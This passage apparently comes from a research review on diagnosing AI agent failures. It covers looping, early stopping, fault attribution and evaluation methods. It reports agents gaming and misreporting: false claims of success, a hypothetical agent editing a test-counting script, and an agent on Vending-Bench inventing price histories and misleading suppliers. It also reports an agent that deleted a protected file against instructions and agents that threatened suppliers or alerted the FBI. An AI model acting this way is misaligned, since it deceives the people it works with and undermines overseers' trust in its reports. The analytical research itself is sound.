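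Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved more like the block stackers. It spent only 14% of its measurements on repeats and often chose a winner based on one lucky reading. When Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns using the final round to re-test its top candidates, they recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing badly among the candidates it had measured. They didn't separately test whether it could judge how far to trust a single reading, so its haste could reflect a weak goal, a preference for novelty or a poor grasp of noise.

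## Why the visible failure is often not the cause

Karim and Keon could find out why their models kept repeating measurements by rerunning the same laboratory with one thing changed. Most of what people know about agent failures comes from less controlled evidence. Researchers collect runs that have already failed, and a person or a language model reads each one and labels the failure, for example as "repeated action" or "premature termination". The cause often occurs much earlier in the run than the labelled behaviour.

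In *ComponentBench* (2026), seeing an agent stuck in a loop gives little indication of why it failed. The study tested agents on sliders, date pickers and other parts of web pages, then sorted 8,864 failed runs by the mechanism behind the failure, such as being unable to drag a slider to the right value or losing an open menu before choosing from it. More than half of the runs (55.8%) ended in a loop of repeated actions, and the share ranged from roughly 48% to 67% across mechanisms. Seeing a loop therefore changes the odds between any two of these mechanisms by a factor of at most 0.67 / 0.48, or about 1.4. The mechanism labels are rough, because a program assigned them partly from the type of component involved.

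Even the name given to a failure can mislead. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that kept writing that it was giving up. A program flagged it as stuck because its consecutive thoughts were nearly identical.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell from a finished run whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They note that an earlier study of failures in teams of agents found poor checking of results in many successful runs too. They say that to show that part of an agent's history caused a failure, a researcher has to restore the agent to the middle of the run, change only that part, and let it continue.

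### Marking the first mistake

Without rerunning anything, a reader can still look for the point where a run went wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues did this for 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, published in September 2026. Agents worked in a computer terminal in 1,851 of the runs, repaired real software in 565, and analysed biological data in 102.

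They count a step as a mistake only if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to a decision that changes something, so just reading a file doesn't count. The decision must be wrong given what the agent knew at the time, so an agent that follows a manual with an undetectable error hasn't made a mistake. The decision must also take the agent off every path that could still solve the task. Taken literally, this last condition rules out recovery, but agents still solved the task in 343 of the runs with a marked mistake, so in practice it seems to mean a step in the wrong direction.

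Two annotators independently looked for the earliest mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements.

The definition works better for wrong actions than for missing ones. In the expense program example, all ten tests the agent wrote may be correct. The mistake appears only when the agent declares the work complete. Even if its effort had begun to slip an hour earlier, probably no step from that hour would count as a mistake.

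Wang, Wen and colleagues also looked for origins in their 95 failed runs. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure typically came another two-thirds of a run later. In 37 of the 88 runs where they could compare, the origin they identified came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. This is partly because the annotators were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run, while Wang, Wen and colleagues were looking for the earliest departure that led to the failure.

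They also found that in 72% of the failed runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. An agent that can't connect an observation on page 40 of its history with a belief on page 3 would behave the same way as an indifferent one.

### Root faults and cascade faults

Rahman and colleagues next had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sort the 6,967 mistakes in the terminal and software runs using a list of 88 types in ten families. Of those types, 78 occurred. The model also judged whether each mistake was new (a root fault) or followed from an earlier one (a cascade fault). Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that a software package is installed, and its next four commands fail because the package is missing. The agent has made five mistakes, but only the false assumption is a root fault.

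The table gives the results for six of the families. The last column shows each family's number of mistakes multiplied by its share of root faults.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Share that are root faults | Approximate number of root faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% | 520 |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% | 360 |
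| Termination | 2.7% | 62% | 120 |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% | 60 |

A rejected command or a repeated action is usually caused by something else, while a reasoning or memory mistake is usually where a problem started. This doesn't mean that most problems start with reasoning or memory, because action faults are so common that they still supply more root faults than any other family, and memory supplies very few. Rahman and colleagues have better support for blaming reasoning and planning when they count only the first mistake in each run. Those two families together account for 46% of first mistakes, and action accounts for 24%.

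Mistakes also come in clusters. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in the software runs and 5.3% in the terminal runs. After a wrong step, it was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time. Rahman and colleagues take this to mean that errors spread, but it could also happen if some runs were much harder than others. Suppose that 90% of steps belong to easy runs, where each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, that 10% belong to hard runs, where the chance is 50%, and that no step influences any other. A wrong step would then follow a correct one 4.6% of the time and a wrong one 37% of the time, because a wrong step is a sign that the run is a hard one. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's history, and their results suggest that some of the clustering does come from errors spreading. Either way, a string of wrong steps, like the 81 turns of waiting for Alex Turner,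 shouldn't be counted as many separate failures.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake may reveal little about its goal, even though an agent that wants the result should go back and repair the damage. Agents recovered from their first mistake in about 76% of the software runs and in fewer than 20% of the terminal runs. The same five models produced the runs in both domains, and it would be odd if they all cared so much more about repairing software. Rahman and colleagues attribute the higher rate in software to feedback, because a failing test exposes an error and a passing one confirms the fix. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. Noticing the mistake made almost no difference to recovery in either domain, although they regard their findings on recovery as less firmly established than the rest.

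### Failures with no turning point

About 43% of the failed runs (588) had no single decisive mistake. The share was 50% for software tasks, 43% for terminal tasks and 28% for science tasks. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that build up over several weak decisions.

A weak goal could easily produce a failed run in which no single step is bad enough to mark, because the agent would take slightly less care than it could at every step. A task beyond the agent's ability could produce the same kind of run if every step is sensible but none leads to a solution. So could a task whose hidden tests check for something that wasn't in the instructions.

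The analysis of first mistakes excludes all 588 runs. If weak goals tend to cause gradual failures, studies that look for a turning point will undercount those failures and make agents' problems look more like discrete errors of knowledge and reasoning than they are.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Researchers usually measure the agreement between two labellers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

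$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the labellers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two labellers each call half of all mistakes root faults. They would agree half the time by chance, so if they agree on 82% of mistakes, kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

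Rahman and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, repeat the sorting. The two models reached a kappa of 0.66 on the family of a mistake and 0.64 on whether it was a root or a cascade fault, but only 0.30 on its exact type. If chance agreement on the exact type were 5%, a kappa of 0.30 would mean they chose the same type for about one mistake in three.

Overlap between the types helps explain the disagreement. An agent that keeps repeating itself could be labelled "repeated same action" (an action fault), "failed to stop" (termination), "circular reasoning" (reasoning) or "lost progress track" (memory). To choose between them, the judge has to decide why the agent is repeating itself, but the label was supposed to identify that cause. Rahman and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusions from single types. Even the better scores for the broad families show only that two related models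 classified the runs similarly, and both could be making the same mistakes.

Without help, language models are also bad at finding where a run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs, and the best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. Someone who pastes a failed run into a chatbot and asks what happened will often get a plausible account that starts from the wrong step.

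### Schemes that can only find a missing skill

The choice of categories can also determine what a study concludes about goals before anyone has read a run. In *TRACE*, Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues studied about 10,000 runs by seven models and asked which abilities agents lack when they fail. They divide failures into problems with actions and plans, with monitoring, and with evaluating the outcome, then map each type to skills such as state-tracking, self-correction and proactivity.

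The half-tested expense program would presumably count as a failure to evaluate the outcome, and the remedy would be to train the agent to check its work. That may be right, but an agent that could have checked its work and didn't bother would receive the same diagnosis. Under this scheme, every failure counts as a missing skill, whether the agent's competence or its goal was weak. The diagnosis therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two explanations, and another 10,000 runs wouldn't change that. Some of the listed skills, such as being proactive, are also odd to call skills, since a manager who complains that an employee isn't proactive is rarely complaining about ability.

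Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *TRACE*, a separate system with the same name, builds training exercises for the abilities an agent seems to lack. The lab assumes that agents fail "because they lack specific capabilities". This is a reasonable assumption for people who want to improve an agent, since they know how to train skills. Better performance after training wouldn't confirm it, though, because reinforcement learning also rewards an agent for using skills it already has.

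*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) sorts failures by where the agent's working loop broke down. Across more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, it attributes 72.5% of failures to problems in carrying out the task, including planning errors and misread instructions, and 27.5% to the agent's design, including its limited memory.

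One of their design categories, "catastrophic forgetting", covers instructions that the agent can still read. In their operating-system example, a user tells an agent not to modify sensitive system files. The agent later runs a script that deletes one, although the instruction is still in its context. The agent may have failed to connect the instruction with the script, or the instruction may have had little influence on what it was trying to do. Calling this forgetting assumes the first explanation, which is the more innocent one.

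High agreement doesn't remove the assumption, because people who share a set of categories can agree perfectly on which one fits best and still have no category for the real cause. Two human experts who labelled 40 of the runs reached a kappa of 0.61, and a language model reached 0.84 with one of them. The model's higher agreement is a little surprising, and it may have picked up that expert's habits.

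A list of failure types may not show what caused the failures. *OptionWorld* (2026), which tests models as long-term personal assistants, attributes 30.2% of failures to missing or unassembled information, 21.3% to not taking or adjusting an available action, and 18.9% to self-imposed restrictions. In one run, an agent helping with a food business noticed on day 10 that an inspection and a pickup overlapped. It tried to ask about this, but the contact was unavailable. It had until day 22 to try again and never did. "Did not take an available action" describes this failure fairly, but either a lapse of memory or a weak goal could explain it, so an investigator would know to test those explanations next.

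### METR's counts for two generations of models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made an early attempt to compare generations of models by how they fail. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they read a random sample of failed runs from a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model released about a year later. They gave each run exactly one label.

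| Failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task prematurely | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The counts don't show that GPT-4 tried hard but didn't know what to do, or that o1 knew what to do and gave up. They are shares of failures, and o1 failed less often, so it may not have abandoned more tasks overall. Each failed run gets only one label, so when the share of looping falls, the share of something else has to rise. The tasks that o1 failed were also harder, as Kwa and colleagues point out, and the rise from 8 to 16 is small enough that it could be due to chance. "Abandoning" also includes submitting an answer without checking it, which an overconfident agent would do however much it cared about the task.

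The drop in looping is so large that it is unlikely to be chance, but the two models ran in different harnesses. GPT-4 produced one command at a time. The harness for o1 had it propose six commands, three of them without regard to its own plan, then score them and run the best. Unlike GPT-4, o1 therefore had a way out of a loop. The harness probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Kwa and colleagues saw models recover better from their mistakes starting with GPT-4o, which ran in the same harness as GPT-4.

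### Longer tasks are also different tasks

Long tasks usually require different skills from short ones, so an agent that succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones may lack those skills, even if its goal seems to fade along the way. In METR's collection, one task, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. Another, which takes eight hours, is to make a financial program about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

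An agent can also fail more often on longer tasks without any change in skill or motivation. If it has a 90% chance of completing each stage and can't repair a failed one, it will complete all ten stages of a task only 35% of the time. If the agent's goal were fading, it would do worse on later stages than on earlier ones of the same difficulty, but you can't tell from the overall success rate whether that happened.

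Wang, Bai and colleagues try to isolate the effect of length with nested sets of tasks. Each set contains all the tasks from the previous one plus some longer ones, so they argue that length is the main thing that varies. But the shared tasks can't explain why success falls from one set to the next. The fall must come from the added tasks, which may be harder in other ways. The longer database tasks, for instance, involve extra filtering operations. The researchers also lengthen tasks by joining several independent ones, which introduces fewer new demands. Even then, the agent has to switch between tasks and check that it hasn't undone earlier work, such as by knocking over blocks it has already stacked.

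The number of steps in a run is an even worse measure of a task's length, because failure makes runs longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues instead define a task's length as the fewest actions that could complete it. By their definition, an agent that takes 50 steps on a simple job because it keeps failing at one part has failed a short task.

A better test would be to give the agent the same subtask early in some runs and late in others. If it did well early and badly late, it evidently had the basic skill. The late failures could still come from a fading goal, but also from the longer text the agent has to read or the errors it has already made.

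*TurnFlow* (2026) took multi-turn conversations in which models consistently failed to meet a user's requirements, and put the facts, constraints and final question from each into a single prompt. The models could solve many of these tasks when they saw everything at once. *TurnFlow* suggests that commitments a model makes partway through a conversation can override what the user currently wants. If so, these models were holding too firmly to an outdated version of the goal.

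## Looping

More than half of the failed runs in *ComponentBench* ended in a loop, whatever had gone wrong earlier. People use the word "loop" for several behaviours with different causes. A model may repeat the same text, such as one sentence of its reasoning, until it reaches its length limit. An agent may repeat a failed action, such as a command that has just returned an error. Or it may keep trying the same plan in different ways, such as by rewriting a function four times based on the same mistaken idea. Researchers understand the repetition of text best, and it can happen without tools or a task.

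### How repeated text keeps itself going

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a process called attention determines how much each earlier token affects that probability. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tracked attention in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

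The models attended mostly to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent hundred or so tokens. This works well in normal writing. But once a model has written the same sentence several times, that sentence makes up most of the recent text. The model attends to it more and so becomes more likely to write it again, and each new copy pushes older material further back. Soon the model is almost certain of each next token.

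Duan and colleagues saw attention rise but didn't test whether blocking it would end the loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gives more evidence about the cause. Small models were trained to find a route through a simple network, and some got stuck going back and forth between two points. Their confidence in going back stayed roughly level as the loop continued. But when one training example in a thousand was a loop, confidence climbed towards 100%. So repetition in the context raised confidence only when the model had also learned that text which has repeated many times tends to go on repeating, as it does in server logs and song choruses.

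A model that has learned this can get stuck in a loop whatever it was trying to do, so the loop is weak evidence about its goal.

The cause of a loop is more informative. Duan and colleagues found that loops of whole sentences usually begin at an impasse, where the model can't solve the problem and doesn't stop. It writes more and more sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait", and restates the same ideas in new words before it repeats itself exactly. A plan loop can therefore turn into a text loop. They built a detector for this change, and in one mid-sized model it flagged 76% of loops before they began, on average 49 sentences ahead. It also raised a false alarm in 28% of normal runs, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.76 / 0.28, or about 2.7.

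Some repetition is simply correct. A model that has to give 1/7 to 500 decimal places must write "142857" more than eighty times.

### Temperature, distillation and hard problems

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At temperature 1, the model picks each token with the probability it has assigned to that token. Lower temperatures favour the more probable tokens, and at temperature 0, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable one. Distillation means training a student model, usually a smaller one, on text that a teacher model has written.

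Pipis and colleagues gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They counted a response as a loop if the same short passage appeared at least 20 times. Every reasoning model looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, one small distilled model looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher model looped in 4%. In another family of models, the smallest looped in 76% of responses and the largest in 37%. Harder problems also produced more loops. The small distilled model looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones.

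They explain this with simple arithmetic. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. The correct step differs from problem to problem, and the student can't identify it among five candidates. The best it can do is split the 70% evenly, which gives each candidate 14%. Restating a fact is easy to learn, so it keeps its 30% and becomes the most likely single option. Greedy decoding picks it, and because the next choice is the same, picks it again.

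More generally, if the easy option has probability $p$ and the student can't distinguish $n$ hard ones, a greedy student will choose the easy option whenever

$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Harder problems have a larger $n$, and so do weaker students.

Raising the temperature helps because the model then chooses less likely options more often. At temperature $T$, the model raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The student in this example restates the fact 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, 48% of the time at 0.5, and 30% at 1. But a higher temperature doesn't help it identify which of the five steps is correct. In one version of the network task, the trained model at temperature 1 took an average of 67 steps, while a perfect student would have needed 25.

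Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion", but the arithmetic includes no preference for playing safe. The easy option's share never grows. It wins only because the model doesn't know which alternative is right and splits the remaining probability among them. This is weak competence, and one of their tests on a real problem supports that reading. The small student had to work with pairs of letters and got stuck restating how to form a pair. When Pipis and colleagues gave its unfinished text to the teacher, which also used greedy decoding, the teacher carried on without looping and made substantial progress.

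Loops can also arise when the model has nothing difficult to learn. In another version of the network task, five routes were equally worth trying, so a perfectly trained model would have given each a probability of 20%. The actual model slightly favoured some routes, and tended to favour the same ones each time it returned to the junction. A greedy model always takes the route it rates most probable, so even a tiny preference can make it repeat the same route. The model reached its destination in 44% of runs when it chose greedily, compared with about 99% when Pipis and colleagues added some randomness. Loops that are this easy to remove reveal very little about the model's skill and even less about its goal.

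Duan and colleagues disagree with part of this. They found no significant link between looping and either a model's size or whether it was distilled. However, they used different tasks, designed to provoke loops, and their main comparison of open models didn't use greedy decoding. They also counted loops of digits alongside loops of sentences. In the Qwen3 family, sentence loops fell from 10% of responses in the 8-billion-parameter model to 4% in the 32-billion one, while digit loops rose from 19% to 26%. Sentence loops also fell with size among the distilled Qwen models, from 45% to 36%. The two studies may therefore agree about loops of reasoning, which matter more for agents.

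### Repeating an action that has just failed

An agent's harness adds each action and its result to the text that the model reads. A long series of identical commands could therefore keep an agent repeating itself, just as a repeated sentence can. But agents also repeat actions because they misunderstand their situation, and many of these repeats are cascade faults, which follow from an earlier mistake.

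*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in environments with hidden rules. In one, the agent has to turn on a set of lights, but each light responds only under certain conditions. For example, light 3 might need light 2 to be on and light 1 to be off. When the conditions don't hold, the agent receives a generic failure message. Xu and colleagues read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which did best on this task of the models they tested. In 13 of those runs, the agent kept repeating invalid actions despite the feedback.

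An agent that presses the same switch over and over may have little interest in the lights, or it may have drawn the wrong conclusion about how they work. Xu and colleagues describe how an agent that turns on light 2 and then light 3 may decide that only light 2 matters. If light 1 is on later, that agent would still expect the switch for light 3 to work and could keep pressing it. The harness made such mistakes harder to correct because it kept the record of actions and results but dropped the agent's earlier reasoning to save space. An agent that had worked out why a switch failed would have had to work it out again.

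When Xu and colleagues gave the agents the hidden rules, Gemini's success rate on the lights rose from 44% to 100%, and GPT-5's from 28% to 100%. The goal and the switches had not changed, so missing knowledge seems to explain most of the failures.

Someone who suspects a weak goal could reply that the rules also save effort, and that the agents hadn't bothered to explore. Limited exploration was the most common problem in the 47 runs, affecting 38 of them. But results from gpt-oss-120b, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, count against this explanation. Raising the effort from low to high improved its success rate from 7.5% to 27.5%. Giving it the rules at medium effort helped far more, improving the rate from 17% to 100%. The rules didn't help on every task, though. Gemini did worse with them on a task about managing a power grid, falling from 30% to 17%.

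### The vending machine runs

Some of the strangest loops come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which agents ran a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, ordered stock by email and told a second agent to fill the machine. None of the steps was difficult, and the best runs made good profits, but every model also had runs that failed.

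The trouble often began when a supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that day, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and tried to stock the machine, but they would not arrive until later in the day, so the attempt failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but many agents looked for another solution instead.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking payment without sending the goods. The goods had arrived, but the agent had checked its inventory only once, before the delivery. It stuck to the same plan of emailing the supplier every day and threatening legal action, with a deadline that eventually shrank from 30 days to one second.

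Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same mistake about a delivery. It also believed that the business would end after ten days without sales, when the rule was ten days of unpaid fees. It announced that it was closing the business, and when the simulation kept charging $2 a day, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. When the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that there was no longer a business to run. Much of this behaviour makes sense for an agent that believes its business is closed and somebody is taking its money, even though it looks like the loss of a goal.

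In a more mechanical failure, an o3-mini agent began to write that it was using a tool without calling it, and it made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages. In each message, it said it was moving on to the next day, so it's hard to argue that it had decided to stop. Its context was filling up with examples of the wrong format, which may have made it more likely to repeat the error.

The most useful run for judging goals is one that recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash decided that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages, although the harness kept telling it to continue. It then noticed that a delivery email had arrived after its failed attempt to restock, so it filled the machine and made some sales. The agent resumed work when its belief was corrected, after reminders of the goal had failed, as one would expect if the goal had survived and the belief was the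 problem. However, this is only a single run.

Running out of memory is another possible cause, because the agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history. For nine models, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day the memory filled with the average day sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.17. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. Nine averages are weak evidence, and three of the models did stop selling within a week of filling their memories. But GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory, and an agent can misread a delivery date without forgetting anything.

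One variation does suggest a weak goal. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini didn't sell more. It seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day, although an agent that wanted profit would have had just as much reason to sell without the fee.

Newer models rarely seem to collapse like this. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of the benchmark, adds difficult suppliers and deliveries that arrive late or not at all. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ending the simulated year with an average of $15,515, give or take about $1,100. With so little variation across five runs, it's very unlikely that any run broke down early. Andon Labs publishes balances but not loop counts, so the leaderboard doesn't show how often agents still loop for a while and then recover. Agents also have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate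 that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

### Detecting a breakdown from tool calls

Reading thousands of runs for loops is slow, so researchers have looked for automatic signs. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, use the entropy of an agent's last five tool calls, which measures how varied they are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the five calls that went to tool $i$. The method reports a "meltdown" when the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

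| Last five calls | Entropy in bits | High enough for an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| read, read, read, read, read | 0 | No |
| read, write, read, write, read | 0.97 | No |
| read, write, search, read, write | 1.52 | No |
| read, write, search, run, read | 1.92 | Yes |

The alarm therefore requires at least four different tools in five calls. It can't detect an agent that repeats one command, because that agent's entropy is zero. Khanal and colleagues use a separate rule for this case, ending a run if the agent makes the same call with the same arguments three times in six steps. The entropy measure also misses an agent that alternates between two or three tools, no matter how long it continues.

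Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks and found that two of the best had the most meltdowns. On tasks that would take a person at least two hours, DeepSeek V3 triggered the alarm in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, while most of the weaker models never did. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler explanation is that the alarm often detects competent work. A programmer who reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and looks up an error message has used four tools in a row for good reasons. To distinguish this from thrashing, an investigator has to know whether the actions serve the same end, which the entropy of tool names doesn't show.

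### Varied means as a sign of purpose

An old test of purpose is whether different actions serve one end. William James described it in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings drawn toward a magnet will press against a card held in the way and stay there, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds a way round. Romeo changes his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that reaches the magnet only by luck.

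Cognitive scientists often illustrate the opposite of Romeo with a digger wasp. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and checks inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported doing this to one wasp about forty times, and she never took the cricket straight in. Daniel Dennett, Douglas Hofstadter and others retold the story to show that behaviour that looks intelligent can be completely mechanical.

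In *The Sphex Story* (2013), Fred Keijzer went back to the original observations and found them less clear than the popular version, which leaves out the wasps that broke the loop. When Fabre tried the experiment on another colony, the wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Later experiments also gave mixed results, and digger wasps behave flexibly in many other situations.

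Reports about AI agents can make the same mistake. The vending machine agent that wrote to the FBI is much more memorable than the one that worked out what had happened and restocked its machine, although both used the same harness. A loop also shows only how an agent behaved in one situation, and the agent may be resourceful in others, like the wasp.

Exact repetition is evidence that an agent isn't pursuing a goal flexibly at that moment, because an agent looking for another way to reach its goal would normally try something else. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agent has a goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents with weak goals fall into exact loops in 6% of runs and agents with firm goals in 5%, because the same mechanical fault affects both. A loop would then favor weak goals by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. An engineer can learn more by deleting the repeated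 text and restarting the agent from just before the loop, with a little more randomness. If the agent tries another approach and finishes the job, the loop was probably an accident of how the model generates text. If it keeps returning to the same plan, a false belief or a competing goal becomes more likely.

Repeating a failed action can be the best way to reach a goal. The vending machine agents, for example, needed to try the same restocking command again later that day. Sonnet's search for executives, support staff and federal agents was much more varied but far less useful. We therefore need to know what an agent believes before we can treat variety in its actions as a sign of purpose.

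With that qualification, varied attempts at the same end are much stronger evidence that an agent has a goal than looping is that it lacks one, because mechanical repetition doesn't produce such variety. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed to. These tactics have little in common except that they help the agent get better deals. The agent had been told to make as much money as it could, so the tactics suggest that it was firmly attached to the goal it was given and pursued it dishonestly.

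Varied attempts can also reveal which goal an agent is pursuing. Suppose the agent with the expense program can't save its ten missing tests because the test folder is locked. If it tries another folder and then pastes the tests into its report, it seems to want the user to have them. If it instead adds ten empty tests to an existing file and then edits the script that counts them, it seems to want the count to reach twenty.

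## Stopping too early

An agent that stops halfway through a job, with its tools working and nobody telling it to stop, doesn't seem to care much about the result. Abandoned tasks made up half of the failed o1 runs that METR read, but they aren't necessarily all signs of a weak goal. An agent may also stop because it thinks it has finished, that the job is hopeless, or that it is about to run out of budget. It may be waiting for permission, or training may have made it prefer short runs. Sometimes the harness ends the run.

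A simple rule shows why these causes are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent keeps working only while

$$pV > c$$

Suppose an agent keeps working only if $pV > c$, where $p$ is its estimate of the chance that more work will complete the task, $V$ is how much completing the task matters to it, and $c$ is how much it minds the extra work. If $V$ is 10 and $c$ is 2, the agent continues as long as it puts its chance above 20%. With the same $c$, an agent with a weak goal, say a $V$ of 3, stops even if it puts its chance at 50%. But an agent with a $V$ of 10 also stops if it puts its chance at 10%, perhaps because it believes it has only a few actions left. An agent with a high $c$, because training has given it a strong dislike of long runs, stops too. Language models may not calculate anything like this, but an observer who sees only the stop still can't tell which of these reasons caused it.

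### Reporting success without having done anything

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated doing a task from knowing that it is done. They put 20 models in simulated houses and gave them tasks such as finding an object or moving it. Each agent saw only a first-person view, got no message about whether its actions had worked, and had to end by reporting the outcome. A program then compared the report with the actual state of the house.

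In the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, the agent had made no progress in 65% to 88% of its false reports of success. It had not moved closer to its target or changed anything relevant, so these were not cases of mistaking a nearly finished job for a finished one. The agents may have badly misjudged the situation, or they may have reported success as a default way to stop. Chen and colleagues say that their data can't separate these explanations.

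Other results from the same study suggest that misjudgment is at least part of the problem. Some episodes required very little work, since the agent only had to look at an object and report its state, such as whether it was on or off. GPT-5.4 still succeeded in only 72.0% of these episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45.6%. Some models also made the opposite mistake. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 of 1,000 episodes, but in 201 of those it never reported success and mostly wandered until its steps ran out. An agent that wanted to save effort would have reported success as soon as it reached the goal.

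In another experiment, the agents learned after each action whether an object was too far away to use or something was blocking their path. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, and its average episode grew from 6.8 steps to 10.8. It evidently would work longer when it knew that its actions were failing, so a false belief explains its early stopping somewhat better than indifference does. Yet its success rate rose by only 0.9 points, mostly because it lacked the skill to complete the tasks.

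False beliefs may also explain some early stops in programming. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gives an agent an empty folder and a long description of a Python library, then tests whether the library it writes works like the original. It has 104 tasks and no limit on the number of turns. In 49.0% of tasks, Qwen3-235B-Thinking declared within 100 turns that it had finished, and its libraries passed only 13.8% of the tests on average. Claude Sonnet 4 never stopped that early, and its libraries passed 37.0%.

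The researchers suspect that Qwen didn't run its code because it had concluded in its private reasoning that the code worked. Qwen ran about 9 commands per task and Claude Sonnet 4 ran about 27, which fits this explanation. But an agent that wanted to finish quickly would also skip testing, and the researchers didn't try to rule that out. Their 100-turn cut-off is also crude, because some of the original libraries have only a few hundred lines and an efficient agent might finish one properly in fewer turns.

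### Waiting for an answer

GPT-5 had a different problem in *NL2Repo-Bench*. It declared completion too early in 13.4% of tasks, but in 84.5% it never declared it. The second figure includes any session that timed out, but GPT-5 averaged only 78 turns per task, and the paper reports that it tended to set up part of the library and then ask whether to continue. Nobody was there to reply, so the session ended.

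An agent that asks whether to proceed doesn't believe it has finished. The question doesn't show that the agent is indifferent to the result either, because a conscientious programmer might check before writing thousands of lines based on a guess. In an ordinary chat, the user would have typed "yes" and GPT-5 might have carried on. The benchmark scored the unfinished library as a failure, but the cause may have been that GPT-5 was trained to work with people and the harness had no user to answer its question.

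Asking a question is also an easy way to stop working, so the agent's goal may still be weak. An investigator could tell the agent at the start that nobody will reply and that it has permission to make every decision itself. If it then finishes the library, it was probably waiting for permission. If it still stops to ask, it may be asking out of habit, or it may not be very interested in finishing.

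### Giving up on large jobs

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents stop with plenty of budget left. The researchers tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks, such as reconciling payments, rebooking travellers and publishing documents. The largest tasks took at least eight times as much interaction with the tools as the smallest. For each task, the researchers ran a scripted solution to confirm it was possible, then allowed the agent as many tool calls as the script had used, plus a margin for mistakes. The instructions stated this allowance.

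They then looked at the runs in which an agent submitted a final answer that failed. In 2.4% of these runs on the smallest tasks and 54.0% on the largest, the agent had completed less than a quarter of its goals and left more than half of its allowance unused.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had to review and publish 81 pages. It completed 11, using 172 of its 1,715 tool calls, and submitted its final answer. When the harness prompted it to confirm that it wanted to end the entire task, it confirmed without doing any more work. The harness had not yet shortened the agent's history, so GPT-5.6 Sol could still read its original instructions.

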